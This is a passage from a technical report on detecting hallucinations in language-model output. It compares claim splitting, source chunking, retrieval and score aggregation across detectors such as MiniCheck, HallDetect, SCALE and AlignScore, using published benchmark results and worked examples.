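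If splitting produces a vague claim, the checker may find no support for it even though the original sentence was supported, which causes a false alarm. Splitting can also hide a hallucination by dropping a claim or losing the connection between two facts. For example, suppose a response wrongly states that the county closed the bridge because traffic had fallen. Splitting this into "the county closed the bridge" and "traffic had fallen" removes the false explanation, and both claims may be supported.

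In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) measured how much accuracy can fall when splitting a claim removes context. They prompted Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, to divide each claim into fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) and look for evidence for each slot separately. On 1,000 short factual claims, this lowered the model's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%. Adding a final check of the evidence against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. Fixed slots are cruder than atomic claims, so the size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to them, but the partial recovery suggests that lost context caused much of it.

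Strong models still split sentences into claims differently than people do. The 2026 paper *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* compared several splitting methods with human-written atomic facts for 635 sentences. The best method, in which Gemini 3 Pro rewrote each sentence to stand alone and then split it, reached an F1 of 81.8%.

### MiniCheck's test of splitting and rewriting

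In 2024, Tang and colleagues tested whether splitting improved accuracy on LLM-AggreFact. They split the claims in nine of its ten datasets into atomic facts (the tenth already consisted of them) and counted a claim as supported only if all its facts were. In a separate test, GPT-4 used the preceding text to rewrite claims so they could stand alone, for instance by replacing "it" with "the Harwick Bridge". The table gives average balanced accuracy, with the change from the original claims in brackets.

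| Checker | Original claims | Split into atomic facts | Rewritten to stand alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3 | 75.6 (+0.3) | 75.3 (0.0) |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 73.3 (−1.4) | 74.1 (−0.6) |
| AlignScore with MiniCheck data | 72.7 | 73.2 (+0.5) | 72.4 (−0.3) |
| MiniCheck-DBTA | 72.6 | 72.7 (+0.1) | 71.2 (−1.4) |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 71.5 (+1.1) | 70.4 (0.0) |
| SummaC, simpler version | 67.9 | 69.1 (+1.2) | 67.7 (−0.2) |
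| QAFactEval, based on question answering | 66.5 | 64.6 (−1.9) | 66.4 (−0.1) |
| SummaC, trained version | 62.1 | 58.8 (−3.3) | 60.8 (−1.3) |

Splitting changed average accuracy by between −3.3 and +1.2 points and multiplied the cost by two to four. Tang and colleagues recommended against it unless it clearly improved accuracy.

The two largest gains from splitting come almost entirely from one dataset, AggreFact-CNN. Each "claim" in it is a whole summary, averaging 58 words, while claims in the other datasets are mostly single sentences. Splitting raised AlignScore from 52.4% to 65.6% on AggreFact-CNN, which adds 1.3 points to the ten-dataset average, more than AlignScore's entire gain. The simpler version of SummaC rose from 51.1% to 62.4% on the same dataset, which accounts for 1.1 of its 1.2 points. So splitting helped these two checkers when a claim was several sentences long and made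 almost no difference otherwise. MiniCheck-FT5, which was trained to check several facts at once, fell from 69.9% to 65.9% on the same summaries.

Rewriting the claims didn't raise any checker's average, although it changed between 11% and 57% of them in the seven datasets where Tang and colleagues applied it. They suggest that a checker can often guess what a pronoun refers to, because the source is about the same subject. Rewriting probably matters more when a system has to search for evidence, since a claim like "The county closed it in 2019" doesn't say what was closed.

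### Weak checkers and long texts gain most

Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let $A_{\text{whole}}$ be a checker's accuracy on unsplit text, $A_{\text{piece}}$ its accuracy on the simpler pieces, and $E$ the share of accuracy lost to bad splits and other added errors. Leaving aside errors in retrieving the evidence for the unsplit text, splitting helps when

$$A_{\text{piece}}\,(1-E) > A_{\text{whole}}$$

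A weak checker that improves from 70% on whole texts to 85% on pieces still benefits from splitting when $E$ is as high as 17%, but a strong checker that improves only from 90% to 92% does worse with splitting once $E$ exceeds about 2%.

Their experiments mostly fit this. On sentences from Wikipedia, three splitting methods lowered the balanced accuracy of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B from 80.0% to between 71.1% and 76.8%. AlignScore, which started at only 54.8%, gained up to two points with two of the methods and lost 2.6 points with the third.

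In another experiment, they joined one to nine sentences from chatbot answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a set number of claims. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 with no splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no higher than the number of sentences. That favors checking sentence by sentence over splitting into atomic claims. But these experiments used a new search for evidence for each claim, so some of the harm from extra claims may come from bad search results. A detector with a fixed source would avoid that problem.

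The definition of an error also affects the comparison. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, found that splitting an answer made prompted judges 7 to 16 points less accurate on a dataset that penalised incomplete answers, because a list of the answer's claims doesn't show what the answer left out. On common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting was 0.5 to 3.3 points better. The result on misconceptions is more relevant here because this report doesn't count omissions as hallucinations.

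### HallDetect

HallDetect, the system that Oukelmoun and colleagues built, is a case for splitting. It runs on a consumer graphics card and checks a response in four steps:

1. A language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, extracts the claims as standalone sentences. The prompt forbids corrections and rephrasing, since a corrected claim would no longer contain the error. The limit is four claims per sentence of the response and ten claims overall, so part of a long response can go unchecked.
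2. The software divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 roughly equal parts. This gives up to 31 overlapping chunks, ranging from the whole document to a sentence or a few sentences.
3. An entailment model with 435 million parameters compares each claim with every chunk. The claim's score is its highest entailment probability minus its highest contradiction probability, which may come from different chunks:

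$$S(c) = \max_k p_E(k,c) - \max_k p_C(k,c)$$

4. HallDetect combines the scores of the $n$ claims using their geometric mean:

$$H = 1 - \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} S(c_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect sets $H$ to 1. It flags the response when $H$ is at least 0.5.

Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate the scoring with made-up probabilities and an article about a new transit plan. The summary wrongly states that the mayor opposed the plan. The highest support probability for that claim is 0.18, and the highest contradiction probability is 0.86, from a sentence in which the mayor praises the expansion. The claim scores −0.68, so the response gets $H = 1$. A reviewer can see both the claim and the sentence that contradicts it.

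When all the scores are positive, using the geometric mean instead of the plain average can change the verdict. If three claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05, the cube root of their product is about 0.35, so $H$ is about 0.65 and HallDetect flags the response. The plain average is 0.63, which would give a hallucination score of only 0.37 and let the response pass.

With more claims, the geometric mean also dilutes an error. The table gives one minus the combined score under four rules:

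| Rule | Three claims: 0.95, 0.90, 0.05 | Ten claims: nine at 0.90, one at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Geometric mean | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Lowest score | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the ten-claim response, HallDetect would miss the bad claim. In long responses, it relies mainly on the rule about scores of zero or less, which works well for contradictions but is less reliable for additions. For example, the transit summary also mentions underground parking, which the article doesn't. The best support for that claim is 0.06 and the best contradiction is 0.21, so it scores −0.15 and triggers a flag. But both numbers are small, and if they were reversed, the score would be +0.15 and a long response could pass.

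Yu and colleagues flag the whole answer if any claim is unfaithful. Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, because taking the lowest score would let a single checker mistake decide the verdict. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (2025) compared several rules, and the harmonic mean did best.

### HallDetect's results

Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect on four datasets, using three language models to extract the claims. The baseline is the same entailment model run once on the whole source and response. The ranges below cover the three claim-extracting models.

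| Dataset | F1, whole response | F1, HallDetect | Precision, HallDetect | Recall, HallDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS-CNN/DM, news summaries | 0.64 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.96–1.00 |
| FalseSum, summaries with planted errors | 0.47 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.86–0.95 |
| TofuEval, dialogue summaries | 0.29 | 0.33–0.36 | 0.21–0.22 | 0.82–0.95 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical answers | 0.43 | 0.46–0.67 | 0.31–0.51 | 0.89–0.98 |

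The best result is on FalseSum, where recall rose from 0.39 to at least 0.86 while precision stayed about the same. On the natural news summaries, much of the improvement comes from flagging more summaries. With Llama 3.1 extracting the claims, HallDetect caught every hallucinated summary, but only 58% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.73. Another detector's precision and recall in the same test imply that at most 54% of the summaries were hallucinated, so flagging every summary would have given an F1 of at most 0.70. On the dialogue summaries, nearly four in five flags were false.

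These results are compatible with the MiniCheck experiment because HallDetect starts from whole responses, where splitting can help most, and uses an entailment model without MiniCheck's special training. In the whole-response comparison, HallDetect both splits the response and divides the source into chunks, and Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. They also didn't test MiniCheck. Their results support splitting and chunking together over giving an ordinary entailment model the whole response and source at once, but they don't show whether atomic claims work better than sentences.

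### Training a model on atomic facts

Splitting a sentence into atomic claims does not always make ordinary entailment models more accurate. In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) split 9,824 test hypotheses from SNLI, the collection of photo captions described earlier, into atomic facts. Four existing models became 0.6 to 0.8 points less accurate when they judged the facts separately and a strict rule combined the verdicts. But 89% of the hypotheses contained only one fact. If splitting left those unchanged, accuracy on the other 11% fell by about six to seven points.

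Huang then built a training set of 625,281 pairs of a caption and a single fact. Some of the facts came from splitting SNLI hypotheses. Huang added more neutral examples by matching captions with facts from other examples, and created contradictions by having a language model make small changes to supported facts. Three small models trained on this set were 0.5 to 1.7 points more accurate on two-fact hypotheses than the same models trained on SNLI, and 7 to 10 points more accurate on three-fact hypotheses. They were 12 to 24 points less accurate on four-fact hypotheses, but there were only 25 of those, so the drop is three to six more wrong answers.

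The gain on three facts is encouraging, though it rests on only 149 hypotheses. It shows that a checker for atomic facts benefits from training on atomic facts. The main comparison is between two kinds of training, with the facts judged separately in both, so it doesn't show whether splitting beats checking the whole sentence. Huang's test also differs from MiniCheck's in almost every other respect. The premises are one-sentence captions instead of documents, the splitter is a specialised model, and the verdict comes from adding up the class probabilities of all the facts. Adding probabilities reduces the effect of one mistaken verdict, but it brings dilution back, because two strongly supported facts can outweigh one that contradicts the source.

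### How false alarms add up

Under the strict rule, every extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it flags a fully supported response of $n$ claims with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If a detector has a 5% false-alarm rate per claim, its errors are independent, and one flagged claim is enough to flag the whole response, it would flag about 64% of 20-claim responses that contain no hallucinations ($1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$).

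| Claims in the response | Good responses flagged, $f$ = 5% | Good responses flagged, $f$ = 1% | $f$ needed to flag only 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 0.26% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% | 0.13% |

Even a short response can contain about forty claims. Tang and colleagues cite biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 atomic facts. False alarms are unlikely to be fully independent, since one confusing passage can cause several in the same response. This clustering lowers the share of good responses that get flagged. With 20 claims and $f$ at 5%, that share would lie between 5%, if all the false alarms fell in the same responses, and 64%, if they were independent.

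False alarms can also make a detector look better at finding hallucinations than it is. Suppose one of the 20 claims is unsupported and the detector has a 70% chance of catching it. The chance that it flags the response is $1 - 0.30 \times 0.95^{19}$, or about 89%. In 19% of cases, it would flag only supported claims, so the verdict on the response would be right but a reviewer would check the wrong sentences. Near-perfect recall on whole responses, like HallDetect's, therefore doesn't show that a system finds the actual errors. Oukelmoun and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no claim-level labels.

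A support threshold of 0.5 that works for single claims will usually be too strict for long responses, because the lowest of 20 scores tends to be lower than the lowest of three even when every claim is supported. One remedy is to flag a claim only when its support score is very low, say below 0.1, but this misses more real errors. The scores must also still separate good claims from bad ones at the extreme low end, and measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.26% there takes thousands of supported claims. Another remedy is to set the threshold using whole responses of about the same length as those the detector will check. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) scores a response by its worst-supported sentence as part of a larger detector. It sets the detector's threshold to guarantee a limit on the share of hallucinated responses missed, but the guarantee doesn't cover false alarms.

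A detector can also show the user only the claims it flags as unsupported, without giving a verdict on the whole response. At a 5% false-alarm rate per claim, a fully supported response of 20 claims would have one wrongly flagged claim on average, which the user can check against the source much faster than the whole response.

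## Long source documents: chunks, retrieval and evidence that gets lost

Many entailment models can't read all of a long source, such as a contract, scientific paper or meeting transcript. A common limit is 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, for the source and the claim together. The models were also trained on premises far shorter than this limit. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a model on five standard entailment datasets whose average premise lengths ranged from 17 to 80 tokens.

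The simplest way to handle a source that is too long is to truncate it, keeping the first 512 tokens and discarding the rest. Suppose the county's full report on the Harwick Bridge runs to 6,000 tokens, with the opening date on the first page and the closure on the last. Truncation keeps less than a tenth of the report, so the model receives no mention of the closure. The claim that the bridge opened in 1931 still gets a high support score, but the true claim that the county closed it in 2019 and the false claim that it closed in 2016 both get low ones. The detector therefore appears to catch errors about the later pages, when it would flag almost any statement about them.

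*LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) estimates that automatic consistency measures cut off more than half of a long source on average. Schuster and colleagues measured the effect on 5,932 examples from DocNLI, which is mostly news, using only claims of 20 tokens or fewer. Their model's F1 stayed high for premises much longer than those it had trained on, then fell sharply near the input limit and was 0.21 for premises over 512 tokens. The position of the drop suggests that missing text hurt performance more than unfamiliar length did.

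Truncation can still work when the important facts come first, as they usually do in news. Schuster and colleagues quote earlier DocNLI results in which a model that cut its input at 512 tokens reached an F1 of 0.61, while Longformer, a network designed for long inputs, reached 0.44. The truncating model was also larger, so the comparison doesn't show that ignoring the rest of a document is harmless.

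### Scoring every chunk and keeping the highest score

A detector can instead cut the source into chunks, score the claim against each one, and keep the highest score. For a claim $c$ and chunks $d_1, \dots, d_m$, the support score is

$$S(c) = \max_{i} \; p_E(d_i, c)$$

SummaC, described earlier, uses single sentences as chunks. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give an example with a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. When their entailment model read the whole article and the whole summary together, it gave a support score of 0.91. Scoring each pair of sentences separately exposes the error:

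| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest score** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

Whether chunks need to be this small depends on the model. Laban and colleagues tested several chunk sizes on six sets of news summaries, checking one summary sentence at a time. With a model trained on ordinary sentence pairs, the simpler version of SummaC had a balanced accuracy of 57.4% on whole articles, 65.2% on paragraphs and 71.2% on two-sentence chunks. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a dataset built from small edits to Wikipedia, it scored 73.1%, 72.6% and 72.5%. Better training data removed the need for small chunks, at least for news articles.

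Very small chunks can do badly on longer and less tidy sources. In *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023) built SCALE, a detector that uses chunks of 512 tokens. It gives a general language model, Flan-T5, a chunk and a claim, asks whether the chunk implies the claim, and converts the logits for "Yes" and "No" into a probability. They tested it on ScreenEval, a set of 52 television scripts averaging 6,073 tokens, with summaries written by people, GPT-4 and Longformer. Annotators judged the summaries sentence by sentence.

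| Detector | Text compared with each claim | AUROC | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE, large | 512-token chunks | 76.1 | 1,991 s |
| QAFactEval | answers to generated questions | 73.5 | 12,132 s |
| SCALE, base | 512-token chunks | 69.5 | 678 s |
| SummaC, trained version | single sentences | 50.9 | 1,153 s |
| Schuster and colleagues' model | single sentences | 42.2 | 12,688 s |

The dataset's published statistics list only 58 inconsistent sentences, so the gap between SCALE and QAFactEval means little. The two sentence-based detectors score much lower, at about the level of guessing. They also use different models from SCALE, but chunk size seems to explain at least part of the difference. When Lattimer and colleagues varied only SCALE's chunk size, AUROC rose steeply up to about 1,000 tokens, and the running time fell. A line of dialogue such as "I told him last night" supports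 almost nothing until the reader knows who is speaking, who "him" is and what he was told.

Large chunks can also help a reviewer find the evidence. SCALE splits the source in half, keeps the half that scores higher, and repeats until it reaches a single line. A ScreenEval script has 309 lines on average, so this takes about nine rounds and 18 scores instead of 309. In 47% of cases, the larger version of SCALE picked a line that annotators had marked as relevant, compared with 34% for Schuster and colleagues' method, which scored every line. A reviewer would still see the wrong line about half the time.

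### Why the maximum lets errors through

Taking the maximum gives an unsupported claim one chance per chunk to pass by mistake. Suppose the model wrongly judges an irrelevant chunk to be supportive with probability $e$, and its errors are independent. With $m$ chunks, an unsupported claim passes with probability

$$1-(1-e)^m$$

At an error rate of 2%, the claim passes about 18% of the time with 10 chunks and 64% with 50. The last row of the table below uses 283 chunks, the average number of sentences per paper in one of Bishop and colleagues' sets of scientific papers.

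| Chunks | Unsupported claim passes, $e$ = 2% | Unsupported claim passes, $e$ = 0.5% | $e$ needed to keep this at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% | 0.51% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% | 0.10% |
| 283 | 99.7% | 76% | 0.018% |

Real detectors won't follow this table exactly. Most chunks of a long document have nothing to do with a given claim, and a good model should almost never find support in them. The mistakes will cluster in the few chunks about the same subject, and in vague claims that resemble many passages. Even so, the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few, so a threshold chosen on two-page articles will usually be too lenient for a hundred-page contract.

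Laban and colleagues designed the trained version of SummaC partly to reduce this sensitivity to a single stray score. It sorts the scores for each summary sentence into 50 bands, counts the source sentences in each band, and learns how to weight the counts. This raised balanced accuracy on their news benchmark from 72.1% to 74.4%. The ScreenEval result shows that it didn't solve the problem of long dialogue.

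Taking the maximum also ignores evidence against a claim. Suppose one page of the bridge report describes a 2016 plan to close the bridge, and a later page gives 2019 as the year the county closed it. If the model mistakes the plan for a closure, the claim "The county closed it in 2016" passes, however strongly the later page contradicts it. HallDetect subtracts the highest contradiction score for this reason. But that score is also a maximum, so more chunks mean more chances for a false contradiction, which would lower the score of a true claim.

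### Evidence divided between chunks

Chunking can also make a detector flag true claims. For example, a source might support the claim that the Harwick Bridge was open for 88 years by giving its opening date, 1931, in one sentence and its closing date, 2019, in another. If those sentences fall in different chunks, neither chunk supports the claim by itself. The chunks' support scores might be 0.20 and 0.15, and a detector that uses the maximum, 0.20, would wrongly flag the claim.

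Splitting the claim doesn't help here, because "open for 88 years" is already a single fact. It would help with "The bridge opened in 1931 and closed in 2019", because each half has its own evidence. Checking atomic claims therefore helps a detector with some scattered evidence, but not when a claim depends on a comparison, a total or a sequence of events.

How often chunking separates related sentences depends on the distance between them. Two sentences at random places in a source cut into ten equal chunks share a chunk only about one time in ten, but related sentences are usually closer together. When the evidence spans 100 tokens and chunks are 500 tokens long, a boundary cuts through it about 20% of the time. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 100 tokens would keep any passage of that length whole, but would require about 25% more chunks. No practical overlap can put the first and last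 pages of a long report in the same chunk. HallDetect's range of chunk sizes includes the whole document, but that helps only if the document fits in the entailment model's input.

A chunk boundary can also separate a sentence from the words that explain it. For example, a chunk may begin with "The county closed it in 2019" but never name the Harwick Bridge, which "it" refers to. The model may then reject a true claim about that bridge or accept a false one about another.

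AlignScore normally cuts a source into consecutive fixed-size chunks, regardless of sections and paragraphs. In *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, Zhong and Litman (2025) tried to choose better boundaries by following the document's structure. They used a discourse parser, a program that builds a tree of how the parts of a document relate to one another. They made the first cuts where the tree branches at the top, then divided any part that was still too long.

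When MiniCheck-FT5 scored one summary sentence at a time, this raised AUROC from 78.7 to 85.2 on arXiv papers, from 83.2 to 87.5 on government reports and from 61.1 to 69.0 on legal opinions. But AlignScore fell from 73.5 to 59.4 on the same legal opinions, and MiniCheck-FT5 fell from 57.7 to 44.8 on summaries of several news articles. The legal set has only 50 summaries, so chance could explain much of both changes there. Across the five datasets of DiverSumm, the main long-document collection in the study, MiniCheck-FT5's average rose only from 68.0 to 68.4. The position of the cuts can evidently matter a lot, but this method of choosing them isn't yet dependable.

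### Retrieving the likely evidence first

Instead of keeping the best score from every chunk, a detector can search for the few passages most likely to matter and check the claim only against those. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Context*, describe such a system from Deepchecks, a company that evaluates applications built on language models:

1. The software splits the response into claims of up to 60 tokens.
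2. A small classifier removes text that makes no factual statement, such as greetings and titles.
3. The software splits the source into chunks and retrieves the most relevant ones for each claim. It chooses the number of chunks so that they fit into 512 tokens together with the claim.
4. An entailment model scores the claim against the retrieved chunks.
5. A final function combines the scores of all the claims and gives extra weight to those that look unsupported.

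*Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues, 2024) also uses compact entailment models to check retrieval-augmented answers. It traces hallucinations back to particular chunks, which gives a person or program a place to start when correcting the answer.

Retrieval reduces the number of chances for error, because the entailment model checks an unsupported claim against three or five chunks instead of hundreds. But those chunks are the ones most similar to the claim, so the model is more likely to wrongly label each one as supporting it.

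The main risk is that the search misses the evidence. Suppose an entailment model passes 95% of supported claims when it has the right passage, and the search finds that passage 90% of the time. If the model rejects every claim whose evidence is missing, the detector wrongly flags 14.5% of supported claims instead of 5%. For claims that need two passages, each found by an independent search, that rate rises to about 23%. A failed search does much less harm when the claim is unsupported, because the detector should flag it anyway, though it might report a contradiction as a mere lack of evidence.

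Gerner and colleagues report an F1 of 0.72 on RAGTruth with publicly available models for the retrieval and entailment steps, and 0.83 with the company's own entailment model and other improvements. They place the second result just behind RAG-HAT, a much larger detector trained on RAGTruth, which scores 0.84. The comparison is probably too favorable to their detector, because its overall precision and recall equal the plain averages of the figures for RAGTruth's three tasks, while the other detectors' overall figures do not.

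The system's F1 was 90.1% on question answering but only 72.2% on descriptions of businesses written from structured records, where more than a third of its flags were false. Gerner and colleagues blame their training data and the difficulty of dividing formatted data into chunks for the lower score. For example, a chunk might contain "Saturday: 9 to 5" without the heading that shows these are delivery hours.

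### Similar text is not always evidence

Most retrieval systems represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pick the passages whose embeddings are closest to the claim's. But a sentence can be very close to a claim without supporting or contradicting it. For example, "We discuss below whether the county closed the bridge in 2019" closely matches the claim that the county closed the bridge that year.

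Schuster and colleagues therefore used the entailment model itself for retrieval. They tested this on ContractNLI, a set of short claims about contracts that average about 80 sentences and 2,400 tokens. The model scored every sentence in the contract, and 61% of the time the top-scoring sentence was one that annotators had marked as evidence. When each method was set to find 80% of the annotated evidence, 41% of the sentences the entailment model returned were evidence, compared with 31% for a good embedding model and 6% for a method based on matching words.

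Taking the maximum score ignores contrary evidence, so the system next joins the sentences that most strongly support the claim to those that most strongly contradict it, and the entailment model reads them together. It does this twice, with the two groups in opposite orders, and averages the results. The average F1 for supported and contradicted claims was 0.42 when the system relied on the strongest single sentence. It rose to 0.51 with one sentence of each kind and to 0.53 with five. The model wasn't trained on contracts, so part of the remaining error probably came from the unfamiliar language. The method doesn't save computation, because the model still scores every sentence first.

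LongDocFACTScore shows how much time retrieval by embeddings can save. For each summary sentence, it finds the three most similar source sentences, adds the sentence before and after each, scores the three snippets, and keeps the highest score. This took 8 seconds on 15 medical papers, compared with 134 seconds when it scored every snippet. The scorer is BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary sentence given the source text. BARTScore isn't an entailment model, but it has the same problem with long input.

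Bishop and colleagues compared the scores with expert judgments using Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. On their dataset, LongSciVerify, tau was 0.44 with a truncated source, 0.61 with three retrieved snippets, and 0.58 with every snippet. The slightly lower agreement with every snippet than with three is what we would expect if extra chunks mostly add chances for false support.

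That result depends on labels from experts who saw only two snippets of the paper for each summary sentence, which the researchers had selected by embedding similarity. If the selection missed the evidence, the experts would mark a true sentence as unsupported, and a detector that missed the same evidence would appear to be right. LongEval, a separate set of 40 summaries of medical papers, avoids this problem because its annotators considered the full articles. Retrieval raised tau on LongEval only from 0.22 to 0.29. Covering the whole source probably does help, but LongSciVerify may make the benefit look considerably larger than it is.

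### When a few sentences are not enough

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) measured how scores change when a detector receives more text around each retrieved sentence. They used science-fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and collections of computer science papers. The table gives average support scores for snippets of one, three and five sentences.

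| Detector | Legal: 1, 3, 5 sentences | Stories: 1, 3, 5 sentences | Science: 1, 3, 5 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36, 0.52, 0.64 | 0.10, 0.18, 0.24 | 0.15, 0.21, 0.27 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.47, 0.53, 0.60 | 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.15, 0.15 |
| SummaC, simpler version | 0.36, 0.38, 0.39 | 0.11, 0.13, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.18, 0.20 |

AlignScore's average nearly doubled on the legal texts, while SummaC's barely changed. The study has no human labels for these claims, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. But experts wrote the story summaries, so the low scores in that column are hard to justify. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's average there is 0.19, which means fewer than 40% of the sentences can score 0.5 or more. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it would flag over 60% of the experts' sentences.

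This is probably because a sentence summarising a plot depends on events spread over many pages, and no five-sentence snippet contains them all. The search may also have missed relevant passages. The experts may have made some mistakes, but surely not enough to explain the result.

Mujahid and colleagues tested the effect of scattered evidence more directly by calculating each claim's average similarity to all the sentences in its source. They took a high average as a sign that the evidence was spread out. Support scores fell as this average rose in the legal texts, and the same pattern was weaker in the stories. AlignScore's scores fell sharply, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's were more stable.

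In the science collections, the scores often rose instead, perhaps because several papers made the same point and any of them could support the claim. Average similarity only roughly indicates where the evidence is, because a general claim can resemble many sentences even when one of them states it outright.

### Reading the whole source in one pass

Newer encoders, the kind of network behind most small entailment models, accept much longer inputs. ModernBERT, released in late 2024, reads up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times the older limit. LettuceDetect, a span detector that Ádám Kovács and Gábor Recski released in 2025, builds on ModernBERT. It reads the source and the response together and labels each response token as supported or unsupported, so it doesn't need to split the response into claims. When both bridge dates are in its input, it can at least connect them, however far apart they are.

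Luna, a detector from 2024, is closer to the chunking methods. Gerner and colleagues describe it as scoring the response's tokens against individual source documents and then combining the scores. This lets it cover a large collection, but it still has trouble when evidence is split between two documents. In their table of RAGTruth results, the large version of LettuceDetect has an F1 of 79.2% and Luna 65.4%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer input, because the two systems also differ in their underlying networks and training. Also, few of RAGTruth's sources are likely to run to thousands of words.

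A larger input limit doesn't entirely solve the problem of long documents. The arXiv papers in LongSciVerify average more than 6,200 words, so many would exceed 8,192 tokens. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepts about 32,000 tokens, which is enough for most papers but not for a book or a large case file. In a standard transformer, computation also grows faster than input length, because attention compares every token with every other. One pass over 8,192 tokens involves about 67 million comparisons per layer, while 16 chunks of 512 tokens involve about 4 million.

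A detector that accepts a long input may still use it poorly. Mujahid and colleagues note that language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long inputs, an effect called "lost in the middle". Training on short documents, as with the original MiniCheck models, also gives a detector few examples of finding one relevant sentence among hundreds or connecting two that are pages apart.

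Some evidence suggests that a capable model benefits from seeing the whole document. Lattimer and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on the ScreenEval scripts. Its F1, averaged over consistent and inconsistent sentences, was 78.0%, compared with 73.9% for the best version of SCALE they tested on this measure, even though SCALE's threshold was chosen to suit the test data. ChatGPT, which at the time accepted only 4,096 tokens and so read truncated scripts, scored 56.5%. GPT-4 was a much stronger model in general, so the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from reading whole scripts.

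### Length is only part of the difficulty

Most of the standard benchmarks can't test detectors well on long documents. Lattimer and colleagues report that examples in the TRUE benchmark generally have fewer than 512 tokens. The SummaC benchmark consists entirely of news, and the articles in the two AggreFact sets average 361 and 519 words. LLM-AggreFact includes meeting transcripts, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that its claims don't require a detector to combine widely separated evidence. A high place on its leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a detector would handle a long contract well.

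Zhong and Litman provide the broadest comparison on longer sources. The table gives AUROC for whole summaries. MiniCheck-FT5 scores each sentence separately, and these scores are averaged to give the summary's score.

| Source documents | Average words | AlignScore | MiniCheck-FT5 | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, XSum | 361 | 75.7 | 79.6 | 83.6 | 75.4 |
| News, CNN/Daily Mail | 519 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
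| Several news articles together | 669 | 46.7 | 57.7 | 55.4 | 51.1 |
| Meeting transcripts | 1,139 | 56.5 | 60.7 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| Government reports | 2,008 | 87.0 | 83.2 | 82.8 | 86.8 |
| Legal opinions | 2,874 | 73.5 | 61.1 | 55.8 | 67.7 |
| arXiv papers | 4,407 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 75.1 | 67.8 |
| Chemistry papers | 4,612 | 61.0 | 59.7 | 63.4 | 61.5 |

The detectors' scores do not fall steadily as the sources in the table get longer. All four detectors do better on government reports than on CNN articles a quarter as long, and their worst results are mostly on short bundles of news articles. Their scores on the two sets of scientific papers differ by 6 to 19 points, although the papers are almost equal in length. Most of these sets contain 150 summaries or fewer, so differences of a few points may be noise, but the larger differences suggest that the type of source and summary matters at least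 as much as length.

Chunked checking works well on some long documents. AlignScore checks government reports in small chunks and reaches 87.0, level with GPT-4o. On arXiv papers, both AlignScore and MiniCheck-FT5 score about ten points higher than GPT-4o. Summaries of reports and papers may often restate a particular passage, in which case one chunk contains all the necessary evidence. GPT-4o scores highest on meetings, where the answer to a question may depend on what several people said at different times.

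Schuster and colleagues also succeeded with text that divides naturally into separate facts. They altered one sentence in the English introduction to a Wikipedia article, then compared each sentence of that introduction with ten translated introductions to the same subject, about 2,500 tokens in total. Across 824 such cases, the altered sentence ranked first for contradiction 68% of the time, compared with 17% for random ranking. A long source of this kind is much easier to check in pieces than a short story, because most sentences in an encyclopedia introduction make sense on their own and another language's version often states the same fact in a single sentence.

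## Errors that remain when the right evidence is in view

An entailment model can receive the right passage and still give the wrong verdict. In the invented examples below, the evidence is only a sentence or two long, so neither document length nor retrieval can explain the errors.

| Difficulty | Source | Claim | Correct verdict |
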